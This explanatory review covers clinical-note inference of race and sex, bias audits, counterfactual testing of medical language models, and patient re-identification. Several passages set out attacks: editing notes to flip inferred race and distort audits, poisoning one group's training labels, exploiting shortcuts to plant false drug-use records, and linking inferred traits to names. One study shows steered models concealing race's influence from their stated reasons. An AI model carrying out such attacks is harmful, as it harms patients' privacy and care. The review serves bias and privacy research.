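| Blogs, age group | 54 | 6.5 | 72.92% | 18.59% |

The edits were fairly subtle. Fifteen volunteers judged 82.5% of the altered texts readable, compared with 84.7% of the originals. They rated the similarity in meaning at 2.99 on a scale from 1 to 4.

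But an accuracy of 8.21% hides gender poorly, because there were only two possible answers. Anyone who knew that the blogs had been through the tool could reverse the classifier's answers and be right almost 92% of the time, far more often than before. To prevent this, the tool would have to aim for an accuracy of about 50%. Li's group acknowledges that a spelling checker or a more robust classifier could also undo some of the protection.

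The tool also needs to query the classifier it is meant to fool, and someone who fears being profiled will rarely have that access. Li, Chen and Wu (2022), in *Adversary for Social Good*, therefore designed the edits using a substitute classifier, as Finlayson's group did with medical images.

Newer tools use language models both to infer an author's traits and to hide them. In *GRASP* (2026), one model guesses the traits, a second rewrites the text to remove the clues, and the two take turns. Such rewriting often fails. In *Beyond PII* (2025), ChatGPT was the best tool tested, and it blocked the inference in 50% of texts. Rescriber, a specialised tool, blocked it in 24% when it replaced personal details and 12% when it made them vaguer. *Human intuition as a defense against attribute inference* (Waniek, Suri and colleagues, 2023) found that people were worse than software at hiding an author's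 gender, apparently because they could not tell which details an algorithm would use.

Removing details is riskier in a clinical note than in a tweet because the details in a note often affect the patient's care. Deleting "reddened" to hide race would also delete a sign of a possible pressure injury, and replacing "hysterectomy" with a vaguer term to hide sex would remove part of the surgical history. Obfuscation is therefore better suited to a copy released for research than to the record doctors use.

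Hospitals that cannot send notes to an outside company would also have to run the rewriting model themselves. According to *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025), methods that repeatedly rewrite a text tend to ruin its usefulness when they run on small local models.

### What a flip would do to a bias audit

When the race field is blank for many patients, a hospital may have to use inferred race to compare the care of Black and White patients. *RIDDLE* (Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky, 2018) describes a classifier built for such gaps, which estimates race and ethnicity from a patient's disease history. Anyone who can change the inferred race can also change the result of the comparison.

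Suppose that 100 Black and 100 White patients all need the same treatment, and that 60 of the Black patients and 80 of the White patients receive it. For simplicity, the classifier gets everyone's race right until somebody edits the notes of 20 Black patients so that it labels them White. The effect depends on which patients those are:

| Notes altered | Treated among those labelled Black | Treated among those labelled White | Apparent gap |
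|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | White patients ahead by 20 points |
| 20 Black patients chosen at random | 48 of 80 (60%) | 92 of 120 (77%) | White patients ahead by 17 points |
| 20 untreated Black patients | 60 of 80 (75%) | 80 of 120 (67%) | Black patients ahead by 8 points |

Random errors shrink the measured gap a little because they mix the two groups. If a group labelled White contains *n*_W White and *n*_B Black patients, its treatment rate is (*n*_W *r*_W + *n*_B *r*_B) / (*n*_W + *n*_B), where *r*_W and *r*_B are the true rates. In the second row, this is (100 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6) / 120, or about 0.77. An attacker who knows which patients went untreated can distort the gap much more with the same number of edits, and in this example makes the hospital appear to favour Black patients.

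Inferred race can distort a fairness audit even without deliberate manipulation. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured this distortion in car insurance prices for about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. They compared stated race with race inferred from name and address, a method that originated in health care research. Each voter's premium was the average for people of the same age and gender in the same postal area.

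Using stated race, premiums for Black voters were $2.66 a month higher than for White voters. Using inferred race, the gap was $3.42, even though 22% of the people whom the method labelled Black were actually White. The researchers calculated that mixing the groups would, by itself, have reduced the gap to $1.71.

The gap widened because the errors were related to premiums. The method infers race partly from where people live, and premiums also depended on location. White people in mostly Black areas were more likely to be labelled Black, and if premiums there were high, this mislabelling raised the average premium for the group labelled Black. After adjusting for age, gender and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with stated race ($1.74).

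An audit based on clinical notes could go wrong in a similar way. If a classifier associates praise for the family with White patients, it may label Black patients White when their nurses wrote warmly about them. Patients whom staff treated coldly would then make up a larger share of those it still labels Black. If those patients also received worse care, the audit would exaggerate the racial gap in care. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but the possibility means a hospital cannot assume its classifier's mistakes will cancel out.

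Two earlier analyses found other problems with using inferred traits to audit for disparities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows that an audit can overestimate a disparity if it assigns people to a group whenever their estimated probability passes a cut-off. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) shows that the audit's error grows with both the classifier's error rate and the true disparity. Asking a sample of patients for their race and comparing their answers with the classifier's predictions would reveal many such errors, and some deliberate edits to the notes.

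### A patient with the wrong profile

The harm to an individual patient depends on how the hospital uses the prediction. If it used inferred race to decide whom to invite to a screening programme for Black patients, it would not invite a Black patient whom the classifier labelled White. Anyone who checks the label can see that error, but a clinical model that infers race internally while predicting something else produces no label to check.

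Ahsan and Wallace looked for such hidden inferences in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, some with a recognisable meaning. One feature responded to phrases such as "African American" and also to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. The strength of this feature alone distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

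The researchers then gave the models summaries of 500 hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. When they strengthened the feature so that the models treated the patient as Black, the share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Strengthening the equivalent feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one.

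The prompt told the models to state the patient's race before answering, but race never appeared in the reasons they gave. In one case, before the intervention, the smaller model answered that the note did not mention race and that the patient was not at risk. Afterward, it described the patient as African American and at risk, and cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. A nurse who read only the reasons could not tell that race had changed the answer.

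The size of the effect is probably close to a worst case. The researchers tuned the strength of the intervention to produce many "yes" answers without spoiling the text. They also changed the model's internal activity directly, which an attacker who can only edit notes cannot do.

An earlier experiment suggests that sex would be easier to manipulate this way than race. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked the model OLMo to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, and 94% of them were women. When the researchers copied the model's internal activity for the word "male" into a single layer and amplified it, every invented patient was a man. Race was spread over several layers, and they could change it only some of the time. They also gave the model real hospital summaries without gendered words and asked about the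 risk of depression. Its answers for the same patient could change with the sex they had set internally.

Neither experiment tested whether editing the text could have the same effect. A phrase that makes a note seem to be about a White patient might also change a clinical prediction based on that note, but Adam and colleagues did not try their "loving and caring" edit on the treatment model.

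## Do altered notes affect some groups of patients more than others?

Altered notes can affect some groups of patients more than others, but the size of the effect depends on the model, and random variation explains part of what looks like bias. Some researchers change a patient's stated sex or race and check whether the prediction changes. Others damage all patients' notes in the same way and check whether the model makes more errors for some groups than for others.

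### Changing only the stated trait

To measure the effect of a counterfactual edit, researchers write each of *N* notes in two versions that differ only in one stated trait. Let *x*ᵢ(*a*) be note *i* with trait *a*, such as "woman", and *x*ᵢ(*b*) the same note with trait *b*, such as "man". If *p* is the model's predicted probability, the mean change is

Δ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*p*(*x*ᵢ(*b*)) − *p*(*x*ᵢ(*a*))].

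Suppose a model gives three patients risks of death of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 with the word "woman" in their notes, and 0.12, 0.33 and 0.49 when it is replaced with "man". The changes are +0.02, +0.03 and −0.01, so the average change, Δ, is about +0.013. Differences in illness cannot explain this result, because the same patients appear in both versions.

The mean change, Δ, can hide changes in individual predictions. If the edit raised half the patients' predicted risks by 0.10 and lowered the other half by 0.10, Δ would be zero. Researchers therefore also report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the final decision changes. Language models may give different answers to the same question, so their flip rate has to be compared with how often the answer changes when the text is unchanged.

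*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a test that adds a phrase, such as a need for an interpreter, to a case that had no such information. The result combines the effect of the trait with the effect of mentioning the subject at all. Swapping one stated trait for another avoids this problem.

### Three classifiers with similar scores

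Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2022), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, applied the method to 9,829 admission notes from MIMIC-III. They rewrote every note to describe a female, a male and a transgender patient, and did the same for ethnicity and age. They tested three BERT-type models, fine-tuned on the same data, that differed only in their earlier, general training. The models had similar AUCs for predicting death in hospital: 0.843 for PubMedBERT, 0.840 for CORe and 0.826 for BioBERT.

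The table shows the average predicted risk of death for the same patients under each description:

| Stated trait | BioBERT | CORe | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 11.9% | 23.9% | 33.5% |
| Male | 12.1% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| Transgender | 11.7% | 22.9% | 32.6% |
| No ethnicity stated | 12.0% | 24.3% | 33.3% |
| White | 11.9% | 23.5% | 32.9% |
| African American | 11.6% | 23.9% | 32.9% |
| Hispanic | 11.8% | 23.7% | 33.1% |
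| Asian | 11.8% | 23.8% | 33.0% |

These shifts are small. Changing "female" to "transgender" lowered PubMedBERT's average predicted risk by 0.9 percentage points, and the largest gap between any two genders was 1.6 points, in CORe. The choice of model mattered far more: PubMedBERT's predictions were nearly three times as high as BioBERT's for the same patients. In PubMedBERT, the four ethnic groups differed by at most 0.2 points, while naming any ethnicity, rather than none, lowered the predicted risk by 0.2 to 0.4 points. A test that only compared notes with and without a mention of one ethnicity could have made this drop look like an effect of being Black or Hispanic.

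All three models predicted a lower risk of death for patients described as transgender than for those described as female or male. Only seven training cases mentioned a transgender patient, which is far too few to show how being transgender affects that risk but was apparently enough to change the predictions. The researchers suspect that the models were influenced by how young these patients were, so an older transgender patient could receive too low a score.

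The differences between models were clearer for diagnoses. PubMedBERT had the highest AUC and was the most sensitive to gender and ethnicity. It predicted a lower probability of most diagnoses when the note contained "transgender", and a higher probability of hypertension and drug abuse when the note contained "African American". CORe and BioBERT were less sensitive, but both lowered the probability of many diagnoses for African American patients, so a doctor who relied on either model might order fewer tests for these patients. The AUCs would not have revealed any of these effects.

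Differences in diagnoses between genders were about ten times larger in the original records than in the models' predictions, so the models used gender as one signal among many rather than simply copying the training data.

BioBERT's predicted risk of death hardly changed with age until patients passed 90, whereas CORe's followed the training data closely. The models gave 73-year-olds a higher risk of heart rhythm disorders than 74-year-olds, apparently because they process the two numbers as unrelated words. A one-digit typing error in a patient's age could therefore change a prediction for no medical reason.

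A model may learn some demographic associations before anyone fine-tunes it. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) reports that ClinicalBERT gave "refused" a lower probability for White women than for White men in otherwise identical sentences. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the p-value was 0.043 and the audit covered several words and groups.

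### Language models and patients' own words

Patients also differ in how they write, and Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues found in *The Medium is the Message* (2025) that this can change a language model's advice. They used 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions tied to one sex. Four models, including GPT-4, answered each patient, and the researchers recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

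They then altered the text in nine ways. The "colourful" version added exclamations and words such as "really", and the "uncertain" version added words such as "maybe". The table shows how often the advice on managing at home changed, and how often it changed to home care for a patient who needed more. Both figures are percentage points above the rate of such changes from rerunning the original text.

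| Change to the text | Advice changed | Wrongly changed to home care |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Swapping the patient's gender changed the advice only slightly more often than putting the text in lower case. Most of the 7.8 points therefore probably reflect a general sensitivity to any change in the text rather than to gender in particular. A separate test of diagnosis on 1,333 written cases also suggests this, since accuracy fell by 7.7 points after a gender swap, 7.0 after typing errors and 8.7 after extra spaces. Gourabathina and colleagues describe the results as overall brittleness, with no consistent direction for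 a given change.

The altered notes still affected the models' advice for men and women differently. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Under most of the changes, women who needed to see a clinician were also more likely than men to lose that recommendation. The models changed their advice about home care more often for men, but they wrongly told women to stay at home more often than they did men.

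These gaps are weaker evidence than a gender swap would be, because the men and women in the data had different complaints, and some complaints may be easier to misjudge. The researchers also removed the gender markers and had each model predict the patient's gender. Even without the markers, similar gaps appeared between patients predicted to be women and those predicted to be men, much as redacted notes can still contain information about race.

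Writing style could affect men and women unequally even if a model ignored gender. Earlier research has linked uncertain and emotional wording with women. If more women than men write that way, a model that gives worse advice in response to such wording will give women worse advice more often.

### How doctors react to the same changes

A change in a model's advice is more worrying if doctors would not change theirs. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 American medical students on 800 texts, which were 200 original cases and altered versions of them. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

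The researchers concluded that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students. They measured this by mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original note reveals about the answer to the altered one. This is a poor measure of stability here, because the models rarely recommended home care and almost always recommended tests. A model that always answers "no" is perfectly stable, but its mutual information is zero because its second answer is already known without seeing the first. A student who answers "yes" to half the cases and repeats every answer after the notes are altered scores ln 2, or about 0.69. Some of the gap between students and models may therefore come from how varied their answers were.

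The students were more sensitive than the models to AI summaries. When an AI system turned a case into a conversation and then summarised it, the students recommended home care over 30% more often and tests about 20% less often. The summary may have left out or played down something important. AI summaries could therefore change doctors' decisions in a hospital even if no model makes a recommendation.

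In a larger benchmark released in September 2026, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten practising physicians, who had an average of 12 years' experience and provided 7,356 readings. The correct answer for each case was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original. On the original texts, GPT-4o agreed with that view 91.7% of the time, and individual physicians did so 90.5% of the time.

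Changing or removing the patient's gender lowered the physicians' accuracy by about 2.2 points on average. The drop was the same for Llama-3.3-70B and slightly larger for MedGemma-27B (3.3 points) and GPT-4o (3.4), but Qwen2.5-32B lost 10.4 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 15.0. The finding that models are more sensitive to gender than doctors are therefore comes mainly from two of the five models.

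Some edits might have changed the case itself. To deal with this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the four kinds of edit:

| | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
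| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

The physicians' row looks better than it should because the researchers kept only cases on which the physicians had been consistent. But the models' losses are still informative because they occurred on cases where the edit did not change the majority medical opinion.

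It is less certain that gender or tone caused those losses. DeepSeek's accuracy on whether the patient should see a clinician fell from 82.8% on the original texts to 59.6% after a gender swap, 59.5% after gender removal, 61.8% with colourful language and 59.0% with uncertain language. Such similar results suggest that the model was reacting to something all the altered texts had in common, possibly that GPT-4o had rewritten them. Asking GPT-4o to copy each case without changing its meaning would have been a useful comparison.

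The physicians' average accuracy also fell when patients used colourful language, from 88.1% on the original Reddit questions and 89.9% on the cancer cases to about 84%. The same change lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

Overall accuracy does not measure which patients are harmed. A gender swap rewrites men as women and women as men in the notes, so a model's accuracy could fall by 10 percentage points without the model favouring either group.

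### How much is bias and how much is noise?

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, measured how often the change occurred and in which direction. They built 9,346 pairs of short emergency cases from MIMIC-IV records. The two cases in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and an invented first name. Five models then assigned each case one of five levels of urgency.

All five models changed the level in more than 5% of pairs, the threshold the researchers had set in advance for random variation. But another part of the experiment suggests that 5% was too low for some models. There, the researchers removed the name, age and gender from both versions, which should have made the texts in each pair identical, so any remaining difference in the answers would be random variation.

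| Model | Level changed, gender differs | Level changed, traits removed | Times the woman was rated less urgent for each time the man was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Nemotron's flip rate was 43.8%, but its answers were even less consistent when the traits were missing. The comparison is imperfect because removing the age could make a model less certain. Still, for Nemotron, Mistral and DeepSeek, the flip rate alone is not evidence of gender bias.

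DeepSeek's ratings were biased against women. When gender was stated, it rated the woman as less urgent in about 8.2% of all pairs and the man in about 3.8%, a ratio of 2.15 and a net disadvantage for women of roughly 4.4 percentage points. Random variation should affect both about equally, and the ratio was 1.00 once the traits were removed. The cases were short summaries that left out the patient's appearance and behaviour, which a triage nurse would also consider.

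A newer audit by the same researchers, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), found much less bias. In November 2026, they tested 17 models in 24 configurations. Each case described a patient of one of four races and either sex. Some versions stated these traits, and others suggested them only through the patient's name.

None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Differences in pain ratings were all reliably within one point on a 0-to-10 scale. The evidence on opioids was less precise, and the smaller of the audit's two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. As with van Aken's classifiers, the choice of model mattered most. The share of answers that gave the same White male patient the high dose ranged from 6% to 93% across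 models.

The two results are compatible. The pain audit relied mainly on 50 cases, too few to detect a gap as small as the one DeepSeek showed in triage. The tasks and models also differed, and a model that rates men's and women's pain alike may still triage them differently.

### Do errors in notes harm some groups more?

Ordinary damage to a note could also hurt some patients more than others without any mention of a trait. Koo (2026) tested this on 8,000 patients from MIMIC-IV in *Towards Robust and Fair Next Visit Diagnosis Prediction under Noisy Clinical Notes*, posted in November 2025. Two language models read a patient's earlier discharge summaries and listed ten likely diagnoses for the next visit. Koo removed laboratory values, duplicated earlier notes, replaced words with sound-alikes or added errors typical of scanning.

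Damaging the notes had almost no effect on average. Gemini-2.0-Flash found 47.9% of the true diagnoses from the original notes and between 47.8% and 48.1% from the damaged ones. But Koo concluded that predictions were less stable for racial minorities, and that the smaller size of these groups did not explain the difference.

The published figures do not support that conclusion. The width of a confidence interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of patients. If White patients, who numbered 5,742, had a width of 0.021, a group of *n* patients should have a width of about 0.021 × √(5,742/*n*). The table compares this estimate with the widths Koo reported for Gemini on the original notes:

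| Group | Patients | Diagnoses found, original notes | Diagnoses found, damaged notes | Reported width | Width expected from group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5,742 | 47.0% | 47.0–47.3% | 0.021 | (reference) |
| Black | 1,153 | 50.4% | 49.9–50.3% | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 381 | 51.7% | 51.3–52.4% | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Asian | 240 | 50.9% | 50.7–52.1% | 0.100 | 0.103 |
| Unknown | 221 | 47.6% | 47.4–48.3% | 0.111 | 0.107 |

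Group size accounts for nearly all of the difference between groups. The intervals were just as wide before Koo altered the notes, and the largest change in the table, for Asian patients, was an improvement. Results for patients aged 18 to 40 varied more than the group's size would predict, but this was also true of the original notes. Results for men and women were almost identical.

An average over all diagnoses could hide harm to patients with rare diseases. For blood and endocrine cancers in the youngest age group, scanning errors cut GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.365 to 0.203, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For another group of cancers, the same errors raised the score from 0.134 to 0.177. Rare diseases provide few cases, so chance could explain both changes.

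Particular words can do more harm than random damage to the text. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether the social history in MIMIC-III notes showed current or past drug use. Among notes with no evidence of drug use, Llama-3.1-70B wrongly reported it in 66.21% of those that recorded that the patient drank alcohol, compared with 28.83% of those that recorded no drinking. Smoking had a similar effect (61.11% against 29.76%).

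Researchers call this a shortcut because the model relies on a clue that often accompanies the answer instead of on direct evidence for it. Sakib's group deleted the mention of alcohol to check whether it was responsible. The error rate fell to 55.17%, closing about 11 points of the 37-point gap. Other details in these patients' notes must account for the rest.

The same model made this error for 74 of the 104 men whose notes recorded drinking (71.15%) and 22 of the 41 women (53.66%). With so few patients, the gap could be partly chance. Qwen-72B showed the opposite pattern, making the error more often for women (68.29%) than for men (60.58%). The men's and women's notes were also not copies with only the gender changed, so their social histories may have differed in other ways.

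An attacker can easily exploit the shortcuts a classifier has learned. If the classifier associates alcohol with drug use, a true statement that a patient has a glass of wine with dinner could help produce a false record of drug use, and nobody reading the note would see anything wrong with it. A later doctor might then distrust the patient when they ask for pain relief.

### Poisoning the data on one group

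Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Hidden in Plain Sight* how an attacker who can change training labels can deliberately bias a model. They used chest X-rays, not clinical text, and trained models to detect pneumonia on a collection of 26,684 images. They targeted one group of patients at a time, such as women or people under 20, and changed between 5% and 100% of that group's "pneumonia" training labels to "no finding". They left the images and the other groups' labels unchanged.

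The resulting models missed more pneumonia in the targeted group. To compare groups, the researchers calculated a vulnerability score, which measures how quickly a group's miss rate diverges from the overall rate as the share of false labels grows. Women scored 3.91 and men 3.59. Among age groups, patients under 20 scored highest (3.85) and those aged 40 to 60 lowest (0.94). The researchers left out patients over 80 because there were too few of them.

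Some of the harm spread to similar patients. An attack on people aged 60 to 80, who scored 2.54, also affected those aged 40 to 60, who scored 1.74. The bias also persisted when the models read X-rays from other hospitals. After an attack on women, women scored 3.18 in one of these collections and 3.12 in another. The attack on patients under 20 did not carry over in the same way because these collections contained no children.

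How easily a developer could detect such an attack depends on the size of the group and on what the developer checks, although the paper's title calls these attacks undetectable. Suppose the model's miss rate for a group rises from 20% to 80%. If the group accounts for 5% of pneumonia cases, the overall miss rate rises by only 3 percentage points (0.05 × 60), which a developer could easily overlook. If it accounts for half the cases, the increase is 30 points. Checking each group separately would expose the attack in both cases, provided the labels are correct. Kulkarni and colleagues also poisoned the validation data, which developers use to monitor training, so a developer who relied on those labels would have counted many of the missed cases as correct.

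The method doesn't require images, so it could also be applied to clinical notes. If someone relabelled deaths as survivals in the notes of one group of patients, a mortality classifier might learn to underestimate that group's risk. It is unclear how well this would work, because the classifier would have to recognise the group from the wording of the notes, whereas an X-ray shows a patient's approximate age and sex whatever the radiologist writes. A classifier could probably recognise sex easily from notes, but race less reliably.

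### When is a different prediction fair?

A prediction that changes with the patient's description may be correct. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the starting dose of heparin, a blood thinner, doubles from 1,500 to 3,000 units when the patient's weight is changed from 50 kg to 100 kg. The dose is calculated from weight, so a model that ignored the change would be dangerous.

Sex usually matters less directly, by making a disease more or less likely. When a note described a man, BioBERT lowered the probability of urinary tract disorders, which van Aken and colleagues consider medically plausible because of differences in anatomy. How much sex matters also depends on the rest of the note. Knowing a patient's sex is useful before a urine test, but much less so once the test has shown an infection. In the example note about the 58-year-old woman, the X-ray already shows pneumonia, so changing "woman"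 to "man" should have no effect on the billing code.

A fair model therefore does not always need a Δ of zero. What matters is the part of the change that medicine cannot explain:

Δ(unexplained) = Δ(model) − Δ(medical).

For example, if a model gives a woman a 20% probability of a urinary infection and an otherwise identical man 8%, its Δ is −12 points. If good evidence supports a difference of 9 points, the model's difference is 3 points too large.

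It is hard to know how common a disease is in each group, because hospital records show only the cases doctors found. If doctors tested Black patients less often for a disease, their records would contain fewer diagnoses, and a model that predicted fewer would appear accurate. Van Aken and colleagues chose not to score the altered predictions against recorded outcomes partly for this reason.

Researchers often avoid the problem by leaving out cases in which sex obviously matters. Young and Matthews excluded 22 triage cases, such as those involving pregnancy or the prostate, from their gender comparison. This works for conditions tied to anatomy, but it does not settle how to handle heart disease, which affects both sexes unequally.

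Physicians, who were consulted for the September 2026 benchmark, can use judgement that a word filter can't, but they can also share the bias the test is meant to find. Young and Matthews cite a study in which half of a sample of White medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people, and those who held them rated a Black patient's pain lower. A model with the same bias would pass a test based on their opinions.

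Even with good medical evidence, two reasonable tests of fairness can give different answers. Among patients DeepSeek-V3.1 rated equally urgent, the hospital had admitted men and women at similar rates, with a gap of 0.013. By that standard, the model treated the sexes alike. But when the same patient was presented as both a man and a woman, the female version was more than twice as likely as the male version to get the less urgent rating. The admission rates compare different people, whose illnesses may differ, while the swap holds the illness constant. The swap therefore comes closer to testing whether a man would be seen sooner than a woman with the same symptoms.

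The lower risk for transgender patients is easier to judge. The notes already state each patient's age, so a model has no reason to lower an older transgender patient's risk because seven people in the training data were young. But making models ignore every rare word would be a mistake. As van Aken and colleagues point out, a rare disease may be mentioned just as seldom in the training notes and still be the most important fact about the patient. They would let medical professionals decide which traits count as risk factors.

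## Can patients be identified from de-identified notes?

Patients can sometimes be identified from de-identified notes, but an attacker usually needs a good deal of other information about the hospital's patients. Guessing that a patient is a woman from Brooklyn is much easier than finding her name, and several prominent experiments only guess traits like these. Models trained on clinical notes can also leak information because they may retain parts of those notes.

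### From traits to a name

In one of the clearest cases, the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney compared Washington State hospital records with news reports about people who had been in hospital. The records gave the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician but no names or addresses. According to Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, she uniquely matched 35 of 81 named patients to their records. But the records were coded data, so Sweeney did not have to infer anything from doctors' written notes.

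With a clinical note, a linkage attack takes two steps. The attacker infers traits that the note does not state, such as where the patient lives, and then filters a list of named people down to those who match. Let *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on be the chances of getting each trait right. If a mistake on one trait is unrelated to mistakes on the others, the chance that all of them are right is

*P*(group) = *P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₖ.

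Only then is the patient among the *n* people who match. If the attacker picks one of them at random, the chance of finding the patient is

*P*(found) = *P*(group) × 1/*n*.

Suppose a list has 100,000 patients, and a model predicts a patient's sex correctly 99% of the time, New York borough 60% of the time and type of insurance 80% of the time. All three predictions are right 47.5% of the time. If 4,000 people on the list match all three, the chance of finding the patient by picking one of them at random is 0.475/4,000, or about 0.012%. That is small, but twelve times the chance with a random pick from the whole list.

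The attacker can also keep the model's top two guesses for the borough. If the correct one is among them 85% of the time, *P*(group) rises to 67.3%. But the number of matches doubles to about 8,000, so the chance of finding the patient falls to 0.008%.

### The New York University study

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested this attack on 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. A widely used program called Philter removed the identifiers. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT to predict six attributes from the remaining text:

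| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Sex | Female or male |
| Neighbourhood | One of New York's five boroughs, or elsewhere |
| Year of the note | 2012 to 2021 |
| Month of the note | January to December |
| Income of the patient's area | Below or above the median |
| Insurance | Public or private |

The six attributes the models predicted were chosen to approximate sex, birth date and postcode, which together single out more than 87% of Americans according to Sweeney's earlier research. The models beat random guessing on all six, even after training on only 1,000 notes. They predicted sex with over 99.7% accuracy, and the month was the hardest to predict.

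To get from guessed traits to an individual, the researchers filtered a patient database by the predictions, trying every possible number of guesses for each attribute. The highest chance of picking out the right patient was 0.34%, or about 1 in 300. An attacker who always guessed the most common values would reach 0.0091% at best, so the models made success about 37 times as likely. The researchers calculated these chances from the accuracy of the predictions and the size of the matching groups, and did not report finding any particular patient.

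The calculation assumes that the attacker's database covers the whole patient population. Jiang and colleagues accept that a partial database would make the attack harder, but missing patients may matter less than extra people who are not patients. If the database lists a random half of the patients, it includes the right one only half the time, but each matching group is also half as large, so the average chance of identifying a patient hardly changes.

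A list of city residents would be far less useful than a list of the hospital's patients. If 30 patients match, and so do 2,970 people who never went to the hospital, the chance of picking the right person falls from 1 in 30 to 1 in 3,000. The database would also have to show when each patient's note was written. Stolen appointment or billing records would record hospital visits, but the voter lists that the researchers mention as a possible source do not.

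The size of the database also limits how far the 0.34% can be generalised. The researchers tested the attack on about 17,000 patients. A random pick from 17,000 people is right about 0.006% of the time, which is close to their baseline and suggests that the database was about that size. A 0.34% chance then amounts to 58 correct picks. In one database ten times as large, ten times as many people would share the same traits, so the chance would fall to 0.034% and the number of correct picks would still be about 58. The researchers apply the 0.34% to the 278 million Americans who live in cities and conclude that more than 800,000 of them would be exposed, but to expose that many, an attacker would need a separate patient list for each hospital-sized population.

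The study probably understates the risk in other ways. BERT is small and old by current standards, and a real attacker would not have to choose at random from the matching group, since they might be able to rule out most candidates using social media. The average also hides large differences between patients, since someone with a rare disease may be the only match.

*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a way to assess the re-identification risk of each note separately. For each note, a simulated attacker produces a shortlist of candidates long enough to include the right patient with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the shortlist has only three names, the hospital can redact the note further or withhold it. The paper compares this with guidance from Ontario's privacy commissioner, which uses a risk threshold of 0.09, or about 1 in 11.

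The "paradox" in the title of Jiang's paper is that the medical content that makes a note useful also helps identify the patient. To show this, the researchers predicted the patient's borough from different versions of the notes. The AUC was 0.828 with identifiers left in and 0.784 after de-identification, so redaction removed little of the information about where people lived. With the diagnosis alone, the AUC was 0.586, weak but better than guessing.

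The researchers conclude that most of the risk comes from details that the law allows hospitals to share. The result for diagnoses gives this limited support. The 0.784 figure is harder to interpret because Philter may have missed some identifiers. NYU Langone has three separate locations, so a leftover building name would be a strong clue to a patient's borough.

### Identifiers left in the text

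Both people and software miss some identifiers. *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019) cites an experiment in which 14 clinicians searched 130 notes by hand and found between 63% and 94% of the identifiers. Software can do well on one hospital's notes and badly on another's. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) reports that one trained model found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes where dictionary-based tools found 97%.

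In August 2026, Palacios's group showed that the human annotations used to score such tests can be incomplete. The group used 100 notes about children with cancer at Texas Children's Hospital, in which three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with instructions based on HIPAA's categories, removed 96.0% of them. Two purpose-built tools, TiDE and OpenMed PII, removed 75.9% and 80.1%, although TiDE ran without the list of known patient details it normally uses. Sonnet missed 211 identifiers, including 61 that were specific to the institution, mostly hospital abbreviations and building names.

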